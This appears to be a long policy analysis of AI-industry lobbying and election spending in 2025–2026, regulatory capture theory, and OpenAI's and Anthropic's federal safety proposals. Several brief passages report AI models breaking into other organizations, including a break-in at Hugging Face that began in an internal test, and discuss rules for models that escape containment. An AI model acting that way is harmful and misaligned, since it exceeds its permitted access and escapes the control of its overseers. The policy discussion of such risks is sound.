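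The consumer group Public Citizen counted 3,570 people who lobbied on AI in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022 (Tanglis and O'Grady, *Generative Influence*, 2026). The 2025 total was 26% of all federal lobbyists. It includes anyone whose filings mentioned AI, self-driving vehicles or data centers even once. Much of this work probably has little to do with frontier safety, since Intuit, which makes tax software, had 51 such lobbyists, nearly as many as Meta's 55.

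Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Their lobbyist counts can't establish this, because companies also hire lobbyists in response to bills, and members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 AI bills. The counts are better evidence that some groups are heard more than others. Corporations and their trade groups did 82% of the hiring, counting a lobbyist once for each client.

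### Pledges, gifts and election spending

Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants light national rules, began with $140 million in announced commitments. It spent at least $54 million on the midterms, according to *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Public First, the rival network that includes Public First Action, put its own spending at more than $63 million. Of these two networks, the one that wanted more regulation spent more, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

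Meta launched two super PACs of its own in 2025. Lau, Tolentino and Lennett (2025) reported in *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that one of them pledged "tens of millions" for state candidates. That pledge was for state races, so it doesn't belong in a total of money spent on Congress.

Meta funds its groups with company money, while Leading the Future takes both company money and personal gifts. Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders together gave it $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports $116 million from the two founders and $50 million from the Brockmans, but these higher figures appear to cover their wider political giving, most of it to Republicans.

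Anthropic has given Public First Action at least $40 million of company money. Stan (2026) notes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that Anthropic restricted its contribution to policy education, so other donors had to pay for the campaigning. The restriction has a limited effect, because with $40 million for education, the group can spend more of its other money on elections.

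### The Brockman donation

The Brockmans' gift drew criticism because OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory safety rules while Leading the Future was spending millions to elect candidates who opposed restrictions. OpenAI replied in a blog post that the couple had given in a personal capacity. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns against Leading the Future, told Reuters that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation" because they know what the public wants. Blaettler said the same leaders had set up a super PAC to oppose candidates who support regulation.

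OpenAI's distinction is real, and nobody has shown that the company's own money went to Leading the Future. But Brockman also signed the White House safety accord for OpenAI, so the public can't easily separate his politics from the company's. The gift is good evidence of what one of OpenAI's leaders wants, but weaker evidence of what the company tells lawmakers. After many employees objected to it, the Brockmans backed out of giving another $25 million, NDTV Profit reports.

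Anthropic's gifts to a group that opposes federal preemption are similarly hard to square with the preemption clause in its own draft bill.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

In November 2025, Leading the Future announced a campaign to defeat Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. His leading opponent was Micah Lasher. The table shows the main spending, as reported in Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*.

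| Spender | Side | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | Over $8 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | For Lasher | At least $10 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of Public First | For Bores | Over $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and safety advocates | For Bores | $2.5 million |
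| Employees of AI companies, giving directly to the campaign | For Bores | Over $450,000 |

NDTV Profit puts Public First's share at $15 million. The AI safety groups outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, but the two sides spent roughly the same amount when Michael Bloomberg's money is included.

WUWM reported that an early ad against Bores warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Other ads attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data analysis company, and for taking donations from its employees. Joe Lonsdale, a donor to Leading the Future, co-founded Palantir. The group may have concluded that Manhattan Democrats cared more about Palantir than about the dangers of state AI laws. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) noted that the group's first ad for an ally, a Texas Republican, did not mention AI directly either.

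Lasher won in June by 39% to 35%, with most of the votes counted. He had been the favorite from the start, with endorsements from the retiring incumbent and the governor. Bores's odds on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% on the day before the vote. The attack may have helped Bores by bringing him national attention and $19 million in support, though his chances could have risen for other reasons. Leading the Future also did not gain a reliable ally in Lasher, who supports a national moratorium on building data centers and said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either side's AI companies.

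### What the November results can show

In November, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, according to an NDTV Profit count made before two of Leading the Future's races were decided. Leading the Future may have won more often because it backed safer candidates, not because its money worked better. If 40 of its candidates each had a 97% chance of winning without any help and the other eight each had a 30% chance, about 41 would win on average even if the money had no effect.

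The real list was probably close to this, since many of the group's candidates were running in safe seats. Most of those in competitive races lost, according to WIRED reporting cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. One was Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost despite $4.8 million from two committees, one in Leading the Future's network and one closely linked to it. But Graham was a Republican in a very good year for Democrats, so her defeat is also weak evidence about the effect of AI money.

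Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, the architect of Colorado's AI law, both won House seats with Public First's help, though they might have won without it.

The November win rates are even less informative because most of the money had already had whatever effect it would have by then. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes an analysis by The Intercept that found the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections.

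Winning candidates may also disagree with the people who paid for ads supporting them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million to support Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

### Why an attack can work even if it fails

Spending against one candidate can change how others behave, even if the target wins. Suppose a legislator expects that sponsoring a safety bill would raise her chance of reelection by two percentage points, but that an $8 million campaign against her would lower it by ten. Sponsoring the bill helps her only if the chance of an attack is below 20%. She may not be reassured if a colleague wins after an attack cuts his chance from 90% to 80%, because her own seat may be much less safe. A super PAC can afford only a few such campaigns, but every possible sponsor has to consider that she could be the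 next target.

The threat of an attack is weaker if rival groups respond by helping the target. If their money reduced the damage from ten points to three, sponsoring the bill would help the legislator unless the chance of an attack was above 67%. The $19 million spent supporting Bores gave other candidates some reason to expect such help.

Transformer compares the campaign against Bores with one by Fairshake, a crypto industry super PAC that spent more than $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Brown won a Senate seat again in November 2026. His return didn't undo any deterrent effect on other members during his two years away.

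Deterrence is hard to measure, because a bill that nobody dares to introduce leaves no record. For example, the idea that the campaign against Bores frightened Governor Hochul is one person's guess. The threat does not seem to have worked very well in Congress, where members proposed stricter bills after the midterms than before. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, told Bloomberg that members would fear voters on this issue much more than pro-AI spending.

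### The order Trump called off

A company with direct access to the president may not need a super PAC. In May 2026 the White House had prepared an executive order under which developers could voluntarily give the government up to 90 days' access to their most powerful models before release. The draft explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. On May 21, hours before the signing ceremony, Trump postponed the signing. He told reporters that he didn't want to "get in the way of" America's lead over China, according to Binkley (2026), in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*.

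*The Washington Post*, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar, had called the president beforehand. Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump* summarizes their reported argument that companies would feel they had to get clearance whatever the order said. Sacks also warned that a later administration could abuse the system. White House officials replied that the order would not bind a future president anyway.

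Musk called the report false and said Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. Meta said the same about Zuckerberg, according to The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. The evidence about Sacks is stronger. *Politico* separately reported that Sacks had called Trump that morning. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* later reported that Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, told others the call had persuaded Trump.

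The industry was divided over the draft. OpenAI's Chris Lehane broadly supported it, while other companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*.

Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. It kept the voluntary framework, the classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and the ban on mandatory licensing, but cut the government's access to at most 30 days before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the only other notable change gave the Secretary of Commerce a role in consultations. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR, called the result a "minor win" for the technology industry and thought Sacks had lost the larger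 fight.

If Sacks's call caused the revision, it delayed the order by 12 days and cut the access period by two-thirds. That would be considerable influence for one phone call. The lost 60 days could matter to a bank that needs time to fix its software. But companies had already been asking for a shorter period, so ordinary lobbying might have produced a similar compromise. And the administration imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models later that month, despite the company's record quarter of lobbying.

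Zuckerberg may have had more influence over the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites one person familiar with the matter, who said he had begun thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. The public would learn very little about a conversation like that from a lobbying budget.

### Research on money and connections

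In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), the economists Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi tested whether US lobbyists sell expertise or access. They used lobbyists' campaign donations to identify which politicians each lobbyist was connected to, then tracked what the lobbyists worked on when those politicians changed committees. Lobbyists tended to follow their politicians to new subjects, whereas lobbyists who mainly sold expertise would have stayed with the same ones. They also found some experts whom politicians of both parties seemed to listen to, but connections earned lobbyists extra pay more consistently than expertise did.

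That finding weakens the argument that lobbying mainly informs lawmakers. But it measures what clients pay for, and clients may overestimate what their lobbyists' connections can achieve.

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the political scientists Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues studied outcomes more directly by following 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington for about four years. They found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success. Most issues ended with no change in policy, which favored whoever was defending the existing rules. Existing policy already reflects past advantages, though, so wealthy interests often need only to keep it as it is, and the researchers did not conclude that wealth is harmless.

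A weak link between spending and winning can also hide a real effect. If each side spends more when it fears losing, heavy spending will often accompany defeat even when it improves the odds of winning. In the Bores race, for example, the attack on him brought in much of the money spent to defend him.

Opponents of a federal safety law have the advantage of defending existing rules, since they need only a filibuster or a veto to block a bill. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, made a similar point after the midterms when he said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". But companies that want Congress to displace state laws also need 60 votes.

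## When a developer supports regulation, whose interest does it serve?

Some companies that lobby on AI ask for safety rules. Officials and critics often suspect that such a company wants rules that will help it more than the public, which they call regulatory capture. The suspicion is reasonable but hard to test, because a rule can be good even if it suits the company.

### What regulatory capture means

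The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He predicted that any industry with enough political power would use the state to keep out new competitors. Such an industry would usually prefer this to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who would share it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start since the board's creation in 1938.

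Stigler also showed how the details of a rule can reveal whom it serves. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. A limit meant only to protect the roads would not have depended on the number of stations.

People now closely associate the phrase "regulatory capture" with Stigler's theory, but his article never uses it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers blame capture for almost any regulatory failure without much evidence. Under their stricter definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, an industry has captured a regulation when it deliberately acts to direct the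 regulation, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and toward the industry's own interest. A critic who alleges capture in this sense has to say what the public interest requires, show that the rule moved away from it, and show that the industry deliberately caused the move.

Carpenter and Moss compare weak claims of capture to a murder case. If neighbors heard a son quarrel with his father days before the father was murdered, the police should investigate the son, but the quarrel alone wouldn't convict him. Historians have often treated a letter from 1892 as proof that the railroads captured the federal commission that regulated them. In it, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of federal railroad regulation. Olney thought the new commission would satisfy the public while its supervision stayed "almost entirely nominal".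 Carpenter and Moss reply that the letter shows only what one interested party expected to happen.

By this standard, a company that drafts a self-serving bill hasn't captured anything until the bill changes the law. But the draft can show what the company wants, much as the station count showed what the Texas truck rule was for.

### How a company can gain from a rule it supports

A rule can raise rivals' costs. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year for a company of any size. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $5 billion, and 10% for a start-up earning $50 million. If the start-up leaves the market and its customers bring the larger company more than $5 million a year in extra profit, the larger company profits from the rule. The economist Sam Peltzman gives drug approval and the banking reforms of 2010 as examples, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler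 on Regulation* (2022). Both may make people safer on balance, but large firms can bear the costs much more easily than small ones.

Supporting a mild rule can also prevent a stricter one. Suppose a developer sees a 40% chance of a strict law that would cost it $500 million in delayed releases, and expects that a mild law costing it $50 million would satisfy legislators. Without the mild law, its expected loss is $200 million, so it supports the mild law. If the chance of the strict law were only 5%, the expected loss would be $25 million, and the developer would oppose the same mild law. Its position can therefore reverse even if its view of the danger stays the same.

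A company may also accept new duties in return for legal protection. Spending $2 million a year on safety reports is worthwhile if publishing them removes a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a $10 billion court judgment, an expected loss of $10 million a year. Preemption can offer similar protection by reducing the number of governments that can make demands of the company.

These possible gains do not show that a company's stated reasons are false. A company that wants to be careful but fears losing business to reckless rivals will also ask for rules that bind everyone. Looking for provisions that a selfish company would want and a public-spirited one would not helps to tell the two motives apart.

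### What policy experts saw in 2024

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) studied how companies influence AI policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staffers, academics, think tank staff and others, mostly in the US. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a list of ways industry can influence policy and said which mattered most for AI.

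| Channel | Interviews that named it as important | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and informational events |
| Influence through academia | 10 | Funding research, or supplying computing power that universities lack |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about training data |
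| Status | 7 | Officials seeking closeness to famous executives |

Influence through the media also came up in seven interviews. Donations and gifts came up in only four, but the interviews took place more than two years before AI super PACs spent over $100 million on the midterms.

Most of the experts feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that developers had not yet commercialized their products, so they had little to protect. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run could cost a billion dollars. The first argument is weaker now that Anthropic earns so much, but training a frontier model is still far too expensive for most start-ups.

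The experts disagreed about why companies sometimes ask for rules. One policy analyst thought that some sincerely accept public safety as a priority. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, which costs them little and forces competitors up to the same level. A size exemption doesn't remove this possible motive, because Anthropic's most serious rivals are other large developers, and a law requiring tests and published frameworks costs more for a developer that has neglected them.

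Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think US AI policy was already captured. The experts were a convenience sample, and the counts show which channels of influence they noticed, not how much each one changed a law. The interviews also took place before any state had enacted a frontier safety law, so the experts were largely predicting. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they see the companies' control of narrative and regulation as a significant threat to the rule of law.

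Dickinson argues that AI is especially prone to capture because it changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Ball also worries about capture, but observes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. He thinks lawyers, teachers, media companies and other groups threatened by AI might also try to capture a central regulator. They could then use safety rules to keep useful AI products out of their own markets, which would harm the public in a different way.

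### The accusation against Anthropic

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Sacks was replying to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had described AI as a powerful and somewhat unpredictable creature, according to Market Briefs.

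The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. Dario Amodei published a long statement rebutting what he called "inaccurate claims", and quoted Vice President JD Vance to support his case. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Fortune (2025) noted that Hoffman says his firm has invested in the company.

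Sacks's claim about start-ups is the easiest part of his accusation to check, and it does not describe SB 53 well. The law exempts nearly all start-ups from its main duties, and Anthropic praised those exemptions when it endorsed the bill. The law would therefore be a very poor way to keep start-ups out of the market. Anthropic might still gain an advantage over large competitors, or win customers who like a supplier with a reputation for safety.

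The charge of fear-mongering is harder to test because it concerns what Anthropic's leaders believe. It has become less persuasive because, in the following year, Anthropic's models found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities and several developers admitted that their models had broken into other organizations. Still, a company that sincerely believes its technology is dangerous can choose remedies out of self-interest.

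An accusation of capture can be a lobbying tactic. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses its title to describe industry interests that complain of capture to defeat regulation. Wei and colleagues also question whether some companies that allege capture are sincere. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and many venture capitalists would gain from lighter rules, which is a reason to check his claims carefully but doesn't make them false.

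Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). A month later, after Amodei called for slower AI development and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, Sacks gave a different explanation. He told them to stop pretending that their motives were "purely altruistic" and said they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack, as WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported. This argument is in tension with his earlier one, because a company faces massive liability for a cyberattack only if its models could really enable one. Liability law is also partly meant to make companies cautious about harming other people.

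Vance and President Trump both responded on September 14. Vance suspected that the companies would benefit from regulation, and said their requests for it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). Trump instead said that regulation could ruin them. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" if strongly implemented, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

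Trump meant to dismiss the executives' warnings, but his remark is also an argument against the capture theory, because companies that sincerely ask for ruinous rules can't be doing it for profit. But nobody has shown that the rules they requested would be ruinous. Complying with the existing state laws costs a large developer a tiny share of its revenue, and even a power to block dangerous models would do little damage to a company if the government rarely used it. The airlines and truckers Stigler described also wanted to stay in business, and they welcomed regulation that kept out competitors.

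### OpenAI's liability shield and federal blueprint

OpenAI's support for SB 3444, the Illinois liability bill, is a much clearer example of a company seeking legal protection. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, lists the "critical harms" the bill covered as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, at least $1 billion in property damage, or a criminal's use of AI to develop a weapon of mass destruction.

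Because the shield excluded only intentional or reckless harm, it would have protected developers that were careless. Suppose a developer negligently skips a test, and its model then causes an accident. If the accident injures 20 people and does little property damage, the shield doesn't apply and the victims can sue under ordinary law. If it kills 100 people, the shield applies, so the developer would have less to fear from lawsuits after the worse accident.

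OpenAI said it supported such approaches because they reduce the risk of serious harm while keeping the technology available. Its representative also told legislators that a federal framework should replace a patchwork of state requirements. Neither argument is a reason for victims of a careless developer to lose their right to sue. A public-spirited company might have asked for clearer rules about what counts as reasonable care, or for some protection for developers that pass a demanding outside audit. Under SB 3444, publishing reports would have been enough to gain protection. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass. Anthropic backed a competing Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

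In May OpenAI disowned the shield and supported SB 315, the Illinois law that requires outside audits. OpenAI probably lost little by giving up the shield, since that bill had drawn criticism and was unlikely to pass. Supporting the audits was a more meaningful concession because it meant accepting a new duty. But a company that feared a stricter law would also have had reason to support them, so the reversal isn't enough to establish OpenAI's motives.

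In its federal blueprint of June 2026, OpenAI said liability rules should not include "blanket safe harbors", which is consistent with the reversal. Khan (2026) reproduces the text and examines it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI proposed annual audits, whistleblower protections and security requirements for model weights. It also wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing center, to conduct a required evaluation of the most capable models before public release. Congress would then preempt state laws on the same risks.

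CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. For example, if the law allowed 30 days and the tests took 45, the developer could release the model with a third of the testing unfinished. Khan points out that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggests a missed deadline could instead lead to a limited extension.

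OpenAI chose a version of the deadline that leaves the final decision with the developer in every case. A decent argument for a deadline is that an understaffed agency could otherwise delay a harmless model for months, but a company worried only about indefinite delay could have accepted an extension of fixed length.

Khan's other main objection is about timing. Congress can displace state laws on the day a federal law takes effect, but CAISI would need years to develop its tests and certify enough assessors. The public could lose working state laws before their replacement was ready. OpenAI could have avoided this by asking Congress to delay preemption until the evaluations had begun. A company that mainly wanted relief from state laws would have had no reason to ask for that delay.

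CAISI would also develop some of its most important measurements with the companies it evaluates. Khan accepts that the agency needs their expertise but warns that a neutral law "sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime". This influence would be hard to see because the law could look strict while the tests were easy to pass. Publishing the tests and letting outsiders check them would reduce the danger.

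The blueprint offers only limited support for the idea that OpenAI wants to shut out start-ups. It targets the most capable models, and in it OpenAI promises to avoid unnecessary barriers for start-ups. But Khan notes that audits and evaluations could impose a cost on a start-up just as it reaches the frontier. The size of that cost would depend on the threshold for coverage and on who pays, and OpenAI specified neither.

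The blueprint asks companies to report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". That wording would probably have excluded the next month's break-in at Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. OpenAI later asked California to require monitoring during training and testing. A company trying to hide such incidents would be unlikely to ask for that, which suggests that the omission was at least partly a failure to foresee the problem.

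### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework eight days after OpenAI's blueprint and asked for considerably more. According to TNW's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the framework proposed required testing, independent evaluation, regular risk reports and a legal power to block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". Fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. At Anthropic's revenue in May, a 1% fine would have cost it about $470 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

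Anthropic's framework would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. This is fairly good evidence against a purely selfish motive, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below the states' threshold, and a company trying to avoid regulation would have kept that threshold. Anthropic also said that Congress should not preempt state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework.

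The draft bill that leaked on October 16 was weaker. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that a model likely to kill only a few people would escape intervention.

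That criticism is fair but incomplete, because Anthropic did not invent the numbers. Anthony Cimino, in a reply that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in his newsletter, said the company had taken them from California law and conceded that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. The FRONTIER Act used the same numbers for its emergency orders, whereas California uses them to determine which risks a company must assess and disclose. A high threshold does more harm when it also determines whether anyone can stop a dangerous model.

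The larger difference from the FRONTIER Act is procedural. If an outside evaluator concluded that a model could soon help someone release a biological weapon, it would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports. To suspend the model, Commerce would have to make its own detailed case to a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and, according to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, show that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe.

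The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, as Hashim explains, and would have to consider the harm that an order would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. A sensible judge would surely consider that harm anyway, since the case would be about an imminent catastrophe, but omitting it from a safety bill is strange.

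The table compares the draft's main provisions with what two imaginary companies might have written. One cares only about its own profits. The other cares about the public but still wants protection from arbitrary decisions.

| Subject | A selfish company's version | A public-spirited company's version | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a model | A court order that is hard to get | A short emergency order, then quick review by a court | A court order, with no deference to Commerce |
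| Evaluators | The company chooses and pays them; anyone may qualify | Licensed evaluators, with rules against shopping for a lenient one | Evaluators register but certify themselves; companies may pay them if the pay doesn't depend on the result |
| Internal use | Beyond the government's reach | Open to a court order | Open to a court order |
| Reporting an escaped model | Only after serious harm | Whenever a model reaches outside systems | Whenever a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems |
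| State laws | Overridden | Overridden only where the federal rule is stronger | Overridden on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
| Later changes | Only by Congress | By an agency too, after public comment | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or safe models |

Self-interest does not easily explain the rows on internal use and escaped models. The reporting duty would apparently have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which the state laws would probably have missed. Mowshowitz argued that such an incident "would not trigger anything" under the draft's thresholds. He is right about the power to block a model, but Cimino's description suggests he is wrong about reporting. Mowshowitz did call the power to halt internal use a big improvement.

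The treatment of evaluators looks much worse. Charlie Bullock, whose comments Mowshowitz collected in an earlier post, warned that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer developers the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Anthropic might choose a demanding auditor anyway, but competitors it considers careless could choose lenient ones. A company that wanted to raise its rivals' safety standards should have been especially keen on licensing. Cimino said Anthropic was still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping" and would propose requirements for evaluators soon.

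Bullock nevertheless partly defended the draft, calling it a "pretty reasonable" bill and saying that Anthropic had done more than other frontier laboratories by proposing it. He thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act by having developers employ auditors continuously and by giving the auditors better access to information. But he judged it weaker overall, mainly because it gave Commerce almost no power to write rules and made emergency shutdowns harder. Hashim praised the draft's security provisions and its handling of automated AI research, but concluded that business interests had taken priority over safety.

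Preemption was the hardest provision to reconcile with the June framework. Alex Bores argued that the draft was weaker than the framework and, in places, than existing state laws. Under Anthropic's own condition, such a draft should not have preempted anything. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, Anthropic was still backing the Massachusetts bill on outside evaluation a month before the leak, while OpenAI objected to the bill's AI provisions and preferred the Illinois approach.

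Cimino replied that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, and that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass a safety law that did not also limit state regulation. He said the company wanted narrow preemption, and that the draft would preserve state laws on child protection, whistleblowers and common-law liability. This plausibly describes a bargaining proposal, but Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic did not need to start with a compromise when political support for stricter rules was growing. Even a public-spirited company might accept a weak bill at the end of a negotiation, but it would usually ask for more at the start.

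The draft does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because it never changed a law. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* relayed a report from July that disagreements with Anthropic had put a bipartisan Senate bill on hold. If the report is accurate, it is better evidence of influence than a leaked draft. To show capture, a critic would still need to know which provisions Anthropic opposed and whether removing them would have harmed the public.

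### A company with reason to fear the government

Much of Anthropic's draft makes more sense if the company was afraid of the Trump administration. The administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026. Export controls then led the company to halt access to two of its most advanced models from June 12 until July 1, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. In September, Trump claimed that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

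Bullock acknowledged that someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit rulemaking and emergency shutdowns if they did not trust the executive branch. A president who disliked a company could shut down its models for political reasons, or get concessions just by threatening to. Cimino made a similar argument for court approval, comparing it with the way courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz also took the risk of abuse seriously, but he thought the government should shut down a dangerous model first and let the company challenge the order quickly afterward. That seems the better arrangement for a model that might help cause mass deaths, because the deaths that could result from a few days of delay would be worse than the money lost in a wrongful shutdown of the same length.

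Fear of the executive branch explains only part of the draft. It gives Anthropic a reason to want an independent judge, but not to let evaluators certify themselves. It is also unclear how well the draft would have protected the company. Cimino said it would not replace the government's export controls, and an export-control order forced Anthropic's models offline in June.

A president can abuse this kind of power by protecting a friendly company as well as by punishing a hostile one. Under the draft, only Commerce could ask a judge to suspend a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. The draft also aimed to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk. A dangerous model could therefore stay in use if its developer had friends in the administration and Commerce chose to do nothing. Someone who distrusted the executive out of concern for the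 public would have wanted the states to keep their power to act. Cimino promised to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's capacity to shut down a model, but he did not promise that they could order a shutdown.

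## When is lobbying against a safety rule legitimate, and how can lawmakers protect themselves?

Anthropic's draft bill may have been partly self-serving, but the company was free to circulate it. The US Constitution protects the right to petition the government, and in 1961 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not stop railroads from campaigning for laws that would hurt truckers. Two well-known views of business ethics differ greatly on whether a company ought to use that freedom to fight a safety rule.

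### Two views of what a company may do

Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, argued that executives work for a company's owners and should usually make as much money for them as law and ethical custom allow. In his view, executives spend other people's money if they cut pollution by more than the law or the company's own interest requires. He compared this to a tax imposed by an unelected person, and thought social aims were the government's job.

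Friedman's article never mentions lobbying. People who extend his view to politics reason that a company may pursue its interests there as it does in the market, provided that it is honest. But Friedman could tell executives to leave pollution to the government because he expected a political process to set the limits. If companies also shape those limits, obeying them constrains them less, so the freedom to pursue profit within the rules doesn't justify letting companies write the rules.

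The philosopher Joseph Heath takes a stricter view in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014). *The Corporation's Place in Society* (Rauterberg, 2016) explains that Heath also thinks managers should normally maximize profits, but only because competition between profit-seeking companies usually benefits everyone. That justification fails when the market does, for example when a factory doesn't pay for the harm its smoke causes. Companies may then use only the strategies that would be open to them under perfect competition.

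Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* lists duties that Heath derives from this principle. Companies should not oppose regulation aimed at correcting market imperfections or erect barriers to entry. On Heath's view, it is therefore wrong for a developer to fight a useful safety rule, or to back a useless one because start-ups can't afford to comply.

Rauterberg finds the principle attractive but utopian, because companies whose ethics reduce their profits do badly in the market. This is a serious objection to asking one developer to pay for safeguards that its rivals skip, but it matters less for lobbying, because a law binds domestic rivals too.

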